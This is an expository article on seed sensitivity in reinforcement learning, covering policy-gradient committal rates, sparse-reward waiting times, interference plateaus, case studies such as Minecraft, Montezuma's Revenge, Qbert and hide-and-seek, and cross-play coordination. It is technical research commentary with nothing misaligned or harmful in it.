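*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a general measure of this contrast, called the committal rate. If the agent happens to sample the same action a at every step, the learning rule's committal rate on a is the largest power κ for which the total probability of the other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps. The rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, because under the natural gradient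 that probability shrinks exponentially.

They proved that a rule isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy if its committal rate on any worse action exceeds 1. The limit is 1 because the sum of 1/t^κ is finite for every κ above 1, which leaves a positive chance of sampling the worse action forever. So the plain softmax gradient converges in probability to the best policy, while the natural gradient, without a baseline and with positive rewards, fails with positive probability. This holds for any number of arms, and a run can end on any of them. A low rate isn't enough to ensure that a rule reaches the best policy, since a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero.

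If the agent could compute exact gradients, both the natural gradient and the plain gradient would always converge to the best reward. The natural gradient would be the better choice because its shortfall from that reward would shrink exponentially, compared with 1/t for the plain gradient. But when the agent has to estimate the gradient from its own actions, only the natural gradient can get stuck.

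Mei and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. To converge quickly on the best action, a rule must commit to that action quickly after sampling it. Without outside information, the rule has no way to distinguish the best action from the others, so it also commits quickly to a bad one. Their theorem covers rules that have the same committal rate on the best action and on at least one worse action, and for which sampling the best action repeatedly is the surest way to raise its probability. Such a rule can either reach the best policy with certainty or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids the trade-off because it makes the rule commit only to the best action, but choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

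A run that is certain to succeed eventually can also take too long to be useful in practice. For the plain gradient in the two-armed bandit, the chance that the learner still hasn't tried the better arm after T pulls falls roughly like T^(−1/(α|b|)), where α is the step size and b is the baseline. With a baseline of −1, a thousand times more pulls cut that chance about a thousandfold if the step size is 1, but only by about half if it is 10.

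### From bandits to seed-sensitive programs

Mei and colleagues use the trade-off to explain why practical algorithms depend so much on the seed. Researchers often interpret TRPO (the method in Islam and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment) and its successor PPO (proximal policy optimization) as forms of the natural gradient. If they gain their speed in the same way, some runs must fail, and users can't avoid having to try several seeds.

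Their remedy is to train an ensemble of independent runs and keep the best one. If each run fails with probability f, all n runs fail with probability fⁿ, so the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable chance of total failure shrinks. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent takes four runs at the 22 per cent failure rate in Chung and colleagues' simulation, and eleven at the 64 per cent rate in the worked example. An ensemble works only if some runs succeed, so adding runs does not fix a flaw that affects every seed.

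The argument about TRPO and PPO is an analogy, since no theorem in the paper covers either algorithm. The proofs concern tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for each action in each state, whereas a neural network shares its weights across states and actions. The paper extends its results from bandits to small tasks with several states, but its rewards contain no noise. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update, and Mei and colleagues leave the effect of that limit to future work. Finally, PPO normally uses a learned estimate of the expected return as its baseline, while the failure proof for the natural gradient uses no baseline.

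In the two-armed bandit the expected return is p, and setting b = p makes both updates positive, so every pull shifts the policy toward the better arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient with this kind of baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1, even with noisy rewards. The baseline works by making the rule less committal rather than by reducing noise, since the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without it. The proof assumes that the baseline is the true expected return, and for noisy rewards it also sets the step size from the true average rewards, neither of which a real agent knows. A learned baseline that starts too low could still cause committal behaviour early in training, when the agent has mostly seen poor actions.

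### What later proofs relax

Several proofs since 2023 have dropped the assumption of noise-free rewards for the plain softmax gradient as well. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that with a small constant step size, the method converges to the best arm with probability 1. It also showed that no arm's probability falls faster than about 1/t, so the agent keeps trying all of them. *Small steps no more* (Mei and colleagues, 2025) extended the convergence guarantee to any constant step size, provided that no two arms have the same average reward.

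The simulations in the same paper show that such a guarantee is little help in predicting the result of a finite run. The task had four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 plus noise, and each of ten seeds ran for a million pulls at each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000 three were. The stuck runs gave almost all their probability to a worse arm. Most of the other runs at those two step sizes got closer to the best policy than any run with a small step size. Ten seeds are too few to rank the step sizes firmly, but the pattern agrees with Chung and colleagues' 5, 14 and 22 per cent. An engineer who stops at a million pulls cannot distinguish a run that would recover after a billion from one that would never recover.

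Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, asked how small the step size must be for good results within a fixed number of pulls, n. He measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. With k arms, the expected regret stays within a constant times k log(k) log(n)/α, as long as

α ≤ Δ_min² / (120 × Δ_max × log(nk))

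where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm's average reward and that of a worse arm. For three arms averaging 1, 0.9 and 0 over a million pulls, the limit is about six millionths.

Part of that caution comes from the method of proof, and the logarithm may be unnecessary. Lattimore expects the squared gap to remain, because he had already found a matching failure in a continuous-time version of the problem. If the step size is a large enough multiple of Δ_min², regret on some bandits grows in proportion to the number of pulls. Two nearly equal arms are therefore the hard case, because the agent needs many pulls to tell them apart and may have committed to one long before then. Choosing between two strategies with almost the same return may be similarly hard in a larger task, though these theorems don't cover such tasks.

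These convergence results do not yet cover neural networks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) comes closer by letting the arms share parameters through a list of features. Under certain conditions on the features and rewards, the plain gradient still converges with probability 1 at any constant step size, but the task is still a bandit.

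There is some experimental evidence for tasks with several steps. Chung and colleagues trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, using the plain gradient and 100 runs per baseline. Agents with low baselines settled on a policy sooner, and some runs got stuck on one that wasn't the best. They also built a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the rooms next to the start and one worth 1 in the farthest room. The agent trained with the natural gradient and the lowest baseline got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more but still didn't fully converge to the best policy.

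The results were less clear with the plain gradient in the four rooms. Raising or lowering the baseline by the same fixed amounts made little difference. When the researchers scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baselines kept the agent's choices more varied, as the theory predicts, but the agent earned less reward.

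## Why do successes in sparse-reward tasks come suddenly, and only in some runs?

In the maze and other sparse-reward tasks, an agent has nothing to learn from until it reaches the reward by accident. Suppose each episode has the same small probability p of that happening. The share of runs that have found it after T episodes is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance p of finding the reward in any one episode is 1 in 100,000, then 39 per cent of runs will have found it after 50,000 episodes, 63 per cent after 100,000 and 95 per cent after 300,000. The runs differ only in luck, but the luckiest 5 per cent find the reward within about 5,100 episodes and the unluckiest 5 per cent take about 300,000 or more.

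In this model, past failures don't affect a run's chance of success. A run that has failed 100,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding in the next 100,000 episodes, the same as a new run. Every run succeeds if it is trained for long enough.

But many programs explore less as training goes on. If exploration stops after 100,000 episodes, the 37 per cent of runs that have not found the reward by then never will, though they would have found it eventually had they kept exploring. Exploration that fades gradually can have the same effect. If the chance of an accidental success in episode t is pₜ, the share of runs that never succeed is about e^(−Σpₜ). As with the bandit learner that can lock onto a worse arm, this share is above zero whenever the sum is finite. For example, if p starts at 1 in 100,000 and halves every 100,000 episodes, the sum is 1.44 and about 24 per cent of runs never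 find the reward.

### Why the learning curve jumps

Under the plain policy gradient with no baseline, an episode with zero reward produces no update, so p stays the same until the first success. In the simplest case a single number θ sets the chance of success, p = σ(θ), and a success raises θ by α(1 − p). When p is small, this multiplies the odds of success by about e^α, or 2.7 for a step size of 1. Starting from 1 in 100,000, the waits shrink quickly:

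| Success | Chance per episode beforehand | Average wait (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 0.0027% | 36,800 |
| 3rd | 0.0074% | 13,500 |
| 4th | 0.020% | 5,000 |
| 6th | 0.15% | 670 |
| 8th | 1.1% | 92 |
| 10th | 7% | 14 |

The sixth to eleventh successes take about 1,100 episodes in total and raise the success rate from 0.15 per cent to about 30 per cent. This looks like a vertical step on a chart of the whole run, which averages about 158,000 episodes, but each success in the step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as the earlier ones did.

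The step size also affects how much runs differ. At a step size of 0.1, a success raises the odds by only about 10 per cent, so the total time depends on many waits for a success instead of mostly on the first. Runs then take over a million episodes on average, but the standard deviation of the total time falls from about 68 per cent of the average to about 22 per cent.

### Plateaus caused by interference

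*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a plateau that appears even when the agent is already earning some reward on every part of its task, so a flat learning curve doesn't always mean that the agent is still waiting for its first reward. This plateau occurs only if learning one part undoes progress on another, as can happen when both use the same network weights, and if learning is on-policy, so that the agent learns little about whatever it does badly.

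Their smallest example is a bandit with two situations and two arms. Each situation has a different correct arm, and the policy includes one number, shared by both situations, that favours one arm over the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations, the average update changes J₁ at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ at the same rate with the labels swapped. The subtracted term is the interference. With J₁ at 0.05 and J₂ at 0.30, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.078 while J₁ falls at 0.005. The agent masters the second situation first and gets worse at the first, which brings it close to a saddle point, where the slope of the objective is zero but improvement is still possible in some directions. Learning almost stops there, then speeds up again once J₁ begins to recover.

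In their simulations, which started from low performance, 20 per cent of on-policy runs crossed a very flat plateau, where the total score rose at a rate of 0.00001 or less. In the two-situation case, J₁ would be about 0.2 per cent at that point. Runs that started with unequal skill in the two situations were more likely to hit such a plateau. With eight situations, most runs learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the previous one.

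Schaul and colleagues removed the very flat plateaus either by giving each situation its own network or by having the agent learn from uniformly random actions. In a larger task, only separate networks would distinguish interference from waiting for a first reward, because they remove the interference without helping an untrained agent find that reward. Random actions could shorten the plateau under either explanation, because they also make accidental successes more frequent.

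Another test would be to start several runs from the same weights. The equations above describe average updates without sampling noise, so they predict equally long plateaus for these runs. Under the waiting-time model, the plateaus would vary as much as those of unrelated runs. The scores of Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs were nearly uncorrelated, which does not fit the equations' prediction of equal plateaus.

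The two mechanisms can also act together. Interference can reduce an agent's success on one part of the task to nearly zero. A real agent, which samples its actions, then has to wait until it succeeds by chance. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that interference between skills, such as eating pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, explains some plateaus in Atari games.

### Telling late from never

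In the two-situation equations, mastering both situations is the only stable end point, so a run on a plateau will eventually succeed. A run that has stopped exploring will not succeed, but its learning curve is just as flat when the engineer stops training.

The timing of first successes across many runs gives some evidence of whether the remaining runs can still succeed. If every run has the same constant chance p of succeeding in each episode, the share of runs without a success falls by the same proportion in each equal stretch of training. A share that levels off above zero suggests, but doesn't prove, that some runs will never succeed. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for half the runs and 1 in a million for the other half. After 100,000 episodes, nearly all of the first half have succeeded, and only about 10 per cent of the remaining runs succeed in each further 100,000. The curve flattens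 as it would if exploration had died out in the remaining runs, although no run has changed how it explores.

A more informative test would be to copy a failed agent many times, continue training the copies with different random seeds, and train the same number of new agents alongside them. If the copies succeed as often as the new agents, the original was probably just unlucky. If they succeed much less often, training has made the reward harder for that agent to find. An engineer can also check whether the agent still tries the necessary actions and, as the saturated walkers show, whether it can still learn from them.

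### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which the player digs up blocks and makes tools in a newly generated 3D world. To get a diamond, the player must first obtain 11 other items, starting with a log and including three pickaxes. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model, with a reward of 1 for each new item in an episode. The agent can learn from the rewards for earlier items long before it sees a diamond.

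Each of the 40 runs used a different seed and lasted 100 million steps. Twenty-four runs (60 per cent) collected at least one diamond by going through all 12 items. The earliest diamond came after 29.3 million steps, and the median time to a first diamond was 74 million steps, or 42 days of play. These figures are for the January 2023 version of the program, and later versions may do better.

Finding a diamond did not lead to a jump like the one described above. The successful runs collected only 50 diamonds between them, and the best run collected six. Since an episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, agents collected diamonds in at most about one episode in 2,200. Every episode takes place in a different world, so an agent can't repeat the route that worked last time.

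Luck accounts for much of the split between the 24 runs that found diamonds and the 16 that didn't. If every run had found diamonds at the same constant rate, 50 diamonds spread over 40 runs would leave 11 or 12 runs with none, and there would be about a 7 per cent chance that some run collected six or more. The actual results are slightly more uneven, which is weak evidence that some agents were better at finding diamonds.

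With more training, most of the 16 runs that found no diamond would probably have found one. Hafner and colleagues report that diamonds became more frequent as training went on, and their program keeps exploring because it mixes 1 per cent of uniformly random choice into the policy. The median time to a first diamond, 74 million steps, gives a rough idea of how many runs were still succeeding late in training. If it covers all 40 runs, four of the 20 runs still without a diamond at that point found one in the last 26 million steps. If it covers only the successful runs, 12 of 28 did. At those rates, another 100 million steps would have produced a diamond in about 9 of the 16 runs in the first case and about 14 in the second.

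Hafner and colleagues had already made blocks break 100 times faster, which removed an obstacle that more training could not have overcome. Breaking a block can normally require holding down the same key for hundreds of steps, and briefly switching to another key resets the progress. If an untrained agent chooses uniformly among 25 actions, the chance that it picks the right one 200 times in a row is about 1 in 10²⁸⁰. By the waiting-time formula, it would still succeed eventually, but no training run could last long enough. Faster breaking would reduce 200 presses to two and raise the chance to 1 in 625.

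*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that attempts the diamond task after learning only from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Because the agent doesn't act in Minecraft during training, it doesn't need to succeed there by accident before it can learn the task, and what it can learn depends on what the human players did.

### Rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

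Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open one of two doors. Researchers have used exploration bonuses to get agents further. These are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames with a bonus, and two without it.

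*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) calculates its bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and converts the screen into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The second network's predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so the program uses the prediction error as the bonus. One run trained without the game score, using only this bonus, found 21 rooms.

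Burda and colleagues suspect that their runs differed because of a few discrete choices, such as going left or right from the first room. A long wait for the first lucky success probably doesn't explain the differences. They note that even a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps, and most of their experiments lasted 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million steps, so random play would have left the room roughly a hundred times. When they repeated one of their settings with ten new seeds, the results differed greatly from the average of the original five, though they say changes to the code may have contributed.

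The paper does not give the share of runs that reached each room, but it describes some exceptional runs. In one group, the average score was 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames, but one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once, with a best score of 17,500. In a larger-scale experiment, the average was 10,070 and one run averaged 14,415.

More training of the same kind probably wouldn't have let most of the other runs complete the level reliably. The bonus shrinks as rooms become familiar, so an agent that doesn't follow up a discovery in time loses its incentive to return. The level also has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and leave two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors earns an immediate reward, which teaches the agent to use its keys early. Its chance of completing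 the level by accident can therefore fall as it gets better at scoring, whereas the waiting-time model has a constant p. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to offset the immediate reward, and that their agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance.

### A bug in Qbert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, which explores by changing the network's weights instead of sampling actions. At each step, the program makes 798 copies of the current network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and has each copy play one game. A weighted average of the best 50 then becomes the next network.

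In Qbert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. A bug that the researchers could not explain kept the game from moving on to the next level, made the platforms blink, and gave the agent close to a million points.

They trained three runs with their main settings. After what they call one hour of training, the average scores were 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850. After five hours they were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The paper doesn't state which run found the bug, but it was probably the highest-scoring one. The agent that found the bug got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, and the top run's average and standard deviation (433,050) match 22 games at about 2,000 points and eight at about 980,000. So one run in three found the bug, some time between the first and fifth hour. With only three runs, the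 true share of runs that would find it could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

It is hard to tell whether the other two runs would have found the bug with more time. The program adds the same amount of noise throughout training, so exploration doesn't fade, and 16 of 24 comparisons across eight games showed a significant improvement between the first and fifth hour. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw long plateaus, and each new copy is only a small variation on the current network. Another Qbert agent had learned to lure an enemy into following it off the edge. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to win one back, and it repeated this instead of completing the level. Since the bug appeared only after a completed level, a run that settles on this strategy has to give up a reliable source of points before it can find the bug. Copies that begin to do so would usually score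 worse, and the program would discard them.

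## Do strategies in multi-agent training always appear in the same order?

In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so its task changes as the copies improve. If one team finds a way to win most games, the other team's reward falls, and a behaviour that used to earn nothing, such as blocking the winning move, becomes worth learning. Once the losing team has learned it, the winners need a new strategy. Researchers call such a sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. If each strategy makes the next one worth learning, runs with different seeds might go through the same strategies in the same order, even though their early games differ.

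### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The best-known example is *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, with three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders get a reward of 1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching objects.

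At first the hiders learn to run away and the seekers learn to chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders spend the preparation time pushing boxes together or against walls, locking them, and hiding inside. The seekers take another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to one of these forts and jump in. The hiders need only about 10 million more to learn to defend against this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

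Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end here. But after about 380 million total episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets agents push themselves even when they aren't standing on the ground, so a seeker that grabs the box underneath it moves the box too. The hiders responded by locking all the unused boxes before building their fort.

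Surfing appeared 270 million episodes after ramp defence, a gap more than twice as long as all the training before it. If the researchers had stopped at 200 million episodes, they would have reported four stages and probably concluded that no new strategies would appear.

Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked to identify the stages, which they could not have done from the reward alone. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box.

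### What three runs can show

The published curves show three independent runs and their average, all marked with the same six stages. The episode count for each stage is a single round figure, with no range across runs. Ramp defence appears at about 110 million episodes in the description of the stages but at 132.3 million in a separate test of training scale, which hints that the timing varies. The difference could come from a different run or from a different rule for when a stage begins.

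Suppose that all three runs followed the described order exactly. If a share d of all possible runs would depart from it, the chance of seeing no departure in three runs is

(1 − d)³

If 37 per cent of all runs went another way, three runs would still agree 25 per cent of the time. By the usual 95 per cent standard, three agreeing runs rule out only the possibility that more than 63 per cent of runs go another way. Ruling out anything above 5 per cent would take 59 agreeing runs. The default program took 34 hours to reach ramp defence in the scale test, so at the same speed each run would need about four days to reach surfing.

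Agents also went through all six stages in three variants of the experiment. Two variants used less varied versions of the game, and the third gave agents separate policy networks, which needed more training. If each variant counts as one more agreeing run, six runs agree and the bound falls from 63 to 39 per cent. This figure is rough because the variants are not repeats of the same experiment and their share of departures may differ.

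### How much of the order is logical?

Six stages can occur in 720 orders, but most make little sense. Hiders gain nothing from keeping ramps away from seekers who don't use them, and seekers can't break into a fort that nobody has built. If running and chasing come first, forts come before ramp use and surfing, and each defence comes after the attack it counters, only six orders remain. Ramp use comes before surfing in three of them and after it in the other three.

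Most of the sequence would look the same in almost any run that completed it, so we learn little about it from the three runs. They are more useful as evidence of whether seekers learn to drag ramps or surf on boxes first. A seeker could in principle learn to surf first, by climbing a ramp wherever it stood and riding a box from there. The hiders would then learn to lock their spare boxes, and the seekers might turn to dragging ramps.

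The waiting-time model for sparse rewards gives a rough idea of how often seekers might find surfing before ramp use. Suppose that once forts exist, seekers take an average of 75 million episodes to find ramp use and 270 million to find surfing, and that both waits are purely random. Surfing would then come first in 75 / (75 + 270), or about 22 per cent of runs. In a set of three runs, all three would still find ramp use first about 48 per cent of the time.

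The true share is probably lower, for two reasons. Surfing includes climbing a ramp, so seekers that have learned to use ramps already have part of the skill. Luck also matters less when each update draws on a lot of experience. In the default setting, each update used 64,000 sequences of 10 steps, as much as one agent experiences in about 2,700 episodes. Most batches will therefore contain an event that happens once in a thousand episodes, whatever the seed.

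The logical constraints also apply only to what agents have a reason to learn, not to what they can do. A hider might get into the habit of locking every object within reach, including ramps, before any seeker has used a ramp. The seekers might then never learn to use them. The rules allow a run to end this way after two stages.

### Changing the game or the learner

Baker and colleagues tested how the sequence depends on variety in the training games. They reported these numbers of stages:

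| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

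All three settings with random walls produced six stages, and none of the four without walls did. That split is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between four stages and two is less certain, because the results include only one number per setting and no count of runs, and a run that stopped at two stages might have gone further with more training.

In two of the two-stage settings, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. This is a different strategy rather than a shorter version of the usual sequence. It may explain why the later stages never appeared, since the seekers have less reason to learn to use a ramp when no fort blocks them.

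Changes to the learning program also cut the sequence short. Runs with a batch size of 32,000 needed only slightly more episodes than the default to reach ramp defence, but runs with 16,000 and 8,000 never reached it. By default, the critic, which estimates future reward, receives information about the whole environment during training, including objects hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, training did not get past ramp use with the same amount of computing. As with the two-stage games, more training might have taken these runs further.

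In some altered games, the stages appeared in the same order but the agents carried one out differently. In a simpler environment with one fixed room, agents could not lock ramps, but the hiders still learned to defend against them by pulling the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. The same four stages, from chasing to ramp defence, appeared when hiders could also earn a reward for eating food while hidden.

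Small changes to the rules could also lead to a different strategy. In another version, food disappeared when eaten and reappeared elsewhere within a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders eventually built a large fort around it. When it was a quarter as wide, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

The most surprising result came from a game in which seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. During the preparation phase, when seekers can't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

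This strategy surprised the researchers, but it was probably not a fluke of a single run, because agents learned trapping under all three settings of a penalty for hiders that went near the walls. The training required ranged from 35 billion samples with no penalty to 140 billion with a penalty throughout the episode. The rules of this game seem to favour trapping strongly.

### Later versions of hide-and-seek

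An independent team could test whether the order holds by repeating the training many times under the original rules. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed too much for such a test. Their agents can fly, so the researchers left out the ramps, which also removed the later stages. They also rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. The agents learned to chase and then to build forts, but the researchers had largely built that order into the training.

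Kamal and colleagues also claim that forts appeared 22.7 million steps earlier than in OpenAI's experiment. They get this figure by subtracting their 2.3 million steps from OpenAI's 25 million episodes. Each of those episodes lasted 240 steps, so the two numbers have different units.

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of hide-and-seek that uses a pretrained AI model instead of agents that start from random weights. One hider plays one seeker. The model receives first-person images of the game, acts by writing short Python programs, and after every round of five games writes down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games).

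The order matches OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence that learning from scratch would repeat it. The model's pretraining had already taught it about walls, ramps and hiding, and may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. It had to turn this knowledge into movements that worked, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover by trial and error that a ramp was useful at all. The results also come from one recorded run, and the reported milestones stop at ramp use, before the stages whose order is least certain. *AgentGarten* warns against using the two sets of numbers to compare efficiency directly.

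### Timelines from other games

Hide-and-seek may be an unusually orderly case, because most of its strategies directly counter earlier ones. Strategies depend less directly on earlier ones in Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and bring it home. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) followed a population of agents through 450,000 games and used a program to sort their play into 32 types of behaviour. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear became common early. Following a teammate peaked about midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base became more common again towards the end.

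This order isn't logically necessary. A team could learn to defend its base before it learned to follow a teammate, so the order might differ between runs. However, Jaderberg and colleagues present only one timeline, and the 30 agents behind it do not count as 30 separate runs because they trained together. They played with and against one another, and the program replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, so a strategy could spread through the whole population. The network's design also affected which strategies appeared at all, as the researchers saw agents wait in the opponents' base only when the network had separate fast and slow parts.

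Two studies from 2026 used ten seeds each, but they measured playing strength, not the order in which strategies appeared. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained agents in a competitive game. Its two weakest runs were still improving after 12,000 episodes, so they may only have been slower than the rest. Self-play scores are a poor guide to progress. In an earlier version of the same program, agents kept winning about half their games against each other, as evenly matched players do, while their win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell to 21.6 per cent.

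The other study, *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), trained ten pairs of runs on GuanDan, a card game for two teams of two. All the runs started from the same trained network. In each pair, one run used the ordinary training signal, and the other also received an estimate of how much each round had changed its team's chance of winning the match.

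In the first five pairs, the extra signal raised the win rate against the starting network by roughly 7 percentage points in three cases and lowered it by 6 or 7 points in the other two. Retesting the same agents over more matches gave the same direction of effect in four of the five pairs, so most of the disagreement was not just testing noise. None of the next five pairs showed a gain, and their average loss was 2.8 points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 4.2).

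Zou and colleagues compared the two runs of each pair at eight points during training. The run that was ahead changed repeatedly, and the extra signal gave its largest advantage at different points in different pairs. Each comparison had a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so some of these changes are noise. Still, the seed affected whether and when the extra signal helped, even though runs that share a starting network should be more alike than runs that begin from random weights.

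## Do separately trained agents learn the same conventions?

If cooperative agents from two runs get the same score, researchers can pair them to check whether they learned the same thing, a test called cross-play. Agents that do as well with each other as with copies of themselves have learned compatible strategies. If they score lower together, they have probably learned different conventions, which are choices that work only because both partners make them. Driving on the left is a convention, since driving on the right works equally well if everybody does it.

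### Four equally good landmarks

Suppose two partners each name one of four landmarks (north, south, east or west) without communicating. They score 1 if they name the same landmark and 0 if they don't. Under self-play, one run may learn always to name north and another always to name west. Each scores 100 per cent with its copy, but together they score 0. If runs choose independently and every landmark is equally likely, two runs match with probability

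4 × (1/4)² = 25%

No single pair scores 25 per cent. A quarter of the pairs score 100 and the rest score 0.

Each run commits to a landmark even though the task favours none. If the agent names landmark i with probability qᵢ, it matches its copy with probability M = Σqᵢ². Under a softmax policy, the slope of M with respect to the adjustable number for landmark i is

2qᵢ(qᵢ − M)

When all four landmarks are at 25 per cent, every slope is zero. If a few chance matches raise north to 28 per cent and leave the others at 24, the slope is about +0.016 for north and −0.005 for each of the others, so north's lead grows. The seed determines which landmark gets the first small lead. Researchers call this symmetry breaking because the landmarks are interchangeable in the task but not in the final policy.

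With more than two seeds, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) set out in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, researchers pair every agent with every other and enter the scores in a square table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The cross-play score of agents A and B averages both seatings:

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A in seat 1, B in seat 2) + J(B in seat 1, A in seat 2)]

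where J is the expected return. A large gap between average self-play and average cross-play means that the agents depend on conventions from their own run.

A small gap alone does not show that the agents cooperate well. Two agents that name landmarks at random have a gap of zero, because they score 25 per cent with any partner. Each agent also appears in several pairings, so a few weak agents can distort the average. If three of eight seeds produce weak agents, 36 of the 56 ordered pairings include at least one of them. Wolski and colleagues had a case like this, and calculated their error margins from pairings that used each seed only once per version of the program.

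### Removing the arbitrary choice

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. In its main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, so they get 1 with a copy of themselves but on average only 1/9, or about 0.11, with an agent from another run. Two strangers would do better to pull the tenth lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

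Other-Play finds that lever by changing the training objective. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In this game they are the ways of reordering the nine equal levers. The agent then maximises

E_φ [J(π, φ(π))]

where φ(π) is the agent's own policy under a randomly drawn relabelling φ. In practice, each partner plays every training episode under its own random relabelling. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then matches its partner in only one episode in nine and averages 0.11. An agent that always pulls the tenth lever earns 0.9 every time, because no relabelling moves that lever. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, Other-Play agents duly earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

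Other-Play helps only in games where some good strategy still works after relabelling. It would not help with the four landmarks, which are interchangeable, so every policy averages 25 per cent under random relabelling.

One such game is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours or numbers. The colours are interchangeable, so one self-play run could learn to use a red hint to mean "play your newest card", while another used a blue hint to mean the same thing. Under Other-Play, one partner's red may be the other's blue, so such a code stops earning points, but a rule such as "play the card I just hinted" still works. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with partners from other runs. In preliminary tests, they also did better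 with human players than the strongest self-play agents of the time.

### Hanabi and Overcooked in 2025 and 2026

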